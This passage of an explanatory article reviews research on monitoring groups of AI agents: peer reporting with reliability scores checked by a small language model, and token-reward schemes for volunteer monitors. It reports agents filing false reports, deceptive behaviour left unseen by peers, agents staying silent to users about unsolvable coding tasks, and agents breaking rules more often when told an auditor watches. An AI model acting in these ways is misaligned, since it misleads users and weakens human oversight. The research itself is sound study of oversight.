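To guard against false reports, Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model check each report before it took effect. The model read the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. This helped in all 12 combinations of environment and badly behaved agent, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This punished an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false reports, and the small model's mistakes could remove honest reporters too.

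Their better designs give every agent a reliability score that depends on its earlier reports. If the checker has confirmed *v* of them and rejected *f*, the score is

simple score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2/3. The escalating version charges 3 points for the first rejected report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on:

escalating score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

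Suppose an agent has filed four confirmed reports. Its score then depends on how many others the checker has rejected:

| Rejected reports | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checker examines the target when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is enough by itself to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the agent in the example needs another agent to report the same target, or has to report it again itself. A low score reduces a reporter's influence but never removes the reporter.

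The escalation makes it harder to hide false reports among true ones. To keep a score of 2/3 after three rejected reports, an agent needs 6 confirmed reports under the simple formula and 36 under the escalating one.

The next table shows how well each design separated violators from well-behaved agents when the bad behaviour came from training. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
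|---|---|---|---|
| Target removed | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Small model checks first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if it fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Check, with simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Check, with escalating score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best design removed half as many well-behaved agents as the simplest one when both removed violators at the same rate. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing agents whose reports failed did worse than chance against badly trained chatbots. It was the best design in all three environments against agents explicitly told to abuse reporting, because a false report was then good evidence of a bad agent. Small differences in the table probably mean little. In a follow-up with four seeds, changing the size of the penalty moved one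 result from 3.13 to 6.61 and back to 3.64, a swing that Ye and Steinhardt attribute to chance.

The escalating score has a weakness that 15 rounds are too few to reveal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score falls towards zero for any agent that makes false reports at a constant rate, however low, including honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. A reporter that is right 95% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 checked reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. A platform that ran for years would have to stop counting old mistakes, or its most active honest reporters would lose almost all their influence.

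Unlike the market experiment, this one mainly measured which agents were removed, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better. The designs improved the sorting of agents, but we don't yet know whether they deter violations.

### A central detector or peers?

The market's detector needs little computation because it checks only a few numbers, and it covers every sale because all sales go through the same software. Few norms for advertising or chatbots can be reduced to numbers like this. A central judge would have to read every post, which for 64 agents over 15 rounds means 960 checks by a language model. Peer reports limit the checks to agents that another agent suspects. The escalating score reduced checking further by ignoring unreliable reporters, and in 8 of the 12 combinations its checker used less computation than one that examined every report.

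Ye and Steinhardt didn't test a central monitor that made the same number of checks on randomly chosen agents. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. If half the agents misbehave, random checks would find many violations too. Peer reports should be more useful when violations are rare, if the reporters are honest.

Peer reporting also misses violations that no peer sees. The marketing agents received only the 4 to 16 most popular posts from the previous round, so in a group of 64, at least 48 posts were not shown to anyone else. A deceptive advertisement with few votes could therefore go unnoticed. The chatbots read only their latest opponent's answer, and in early trials they rarely reported even obvious violations until the instructions included a reminder to consider reporting.

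Agents may also stay silent about problems they notice. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) mentions earlier tests with coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, where agents often recognised the conflict but didn't tell the user. Those agents were silent about their own work, so they might be more willing to report a competitor. Merely announcing a central monitor may not help either. In the paper's newer experiment, teams of agents were told not to discuss their tasks, but they did so about twice as often when their instructions mentioned a human auditor reading the chat.

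### Paying agents to monitor

Ye and Steinhardt's agents earned nothing for an accurate report but could gain from any removal, deserved or not. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) uses an internal currency, like the 2016 scheme for decentralised monitoring, to provide better incentives. Its example is a website that bans abusive posts and copyrighted images. An agent pays one token to submit a post, and the site picks a volunteer at random to check it. If the volunteer proves a violation, the site discards the post and rewards the volunteer. A volunteer that finds no violation receives no reward.

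Suppose one post in five breaks a norm by accident. The reward for finding a violation is then 1/0.2, or 5 tokens, so checking a post earns one token on average, which is what it costs to submit one. Agents that want to keep posting therefore have to keep checking. The fee for a post goes to one randomly chosen agent, and another agent with at least five tokens pays the reward, so the number of tokens in circulation stays the same.

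The main theorem concerns agents that volunteer whenever they have fewer than *k* tokens. For any ε above zero, if there are enough agents and they value future benefits almost as much as present ones, there is a *k* for which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating while the others follow the strategy. If all agents follow it, every post gets checked, so no accidental violation reaches the site. However, nobody checking anything is also an equilibrium. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the site announce the strategy it wants agents to follow.

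Deliberate violations, which no such scheme can eliminate entirely, need a different approach. Suppose a banned post is worth 2 to its author and an acceptable one is worth 1. If the site has half of all posts checked, a banned post is worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 1, the same as an acceptable post, so the author gains nothing by breaking the rule. The site chooses a tolerable rate of violations, such as 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens. It orders more checks when violations rise above that rate and fewer when they fall below it. Alechina and colleagues prove that this also gives an approximate equilibrium, with violations at the chosen rate.

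Agents gain nothing by lying under this system, because they have no proof for a false accusation and forfeit the reward if they stay silent about a real violation. Choosing the monitor at random also prevents agents from picking their competitors as targets. Ye and Steinhardt suggest a similar approach for future work, in which each agent would occasionally have to review another randomly chosen agent.

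The two designs also differ in how they treat newcomers. An agent that joins the website starts with no tokens, so it can't escape its share of the checking by leaving and coming back under another name. In Ye and Steinhardt's design, a new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, so an agent whose score had dropped to 0.24 would benefit from rejoining under a new identity. This problem didn't arise in the simulations because agents couldn't rejoin.

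The theorems assume that anyone can verify a violation almost instantly, and they cover only bans on single actions. The accompanying simulations, with groups of up to 25,000 simple agents, tested whether the supply of tokens stays stable, not whether language models would respond to the reward. For norms that depend on judgement, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines tokens with peer prediction, which rewards reviewers by comparing their verdicts with one another. This suits deceptive advertising better, because reasonable reviewers may disagree about when exaggeration becomes deception. But if most reviewers ran on the same language model, they could make the same mistake and be rewarded for agreeing.
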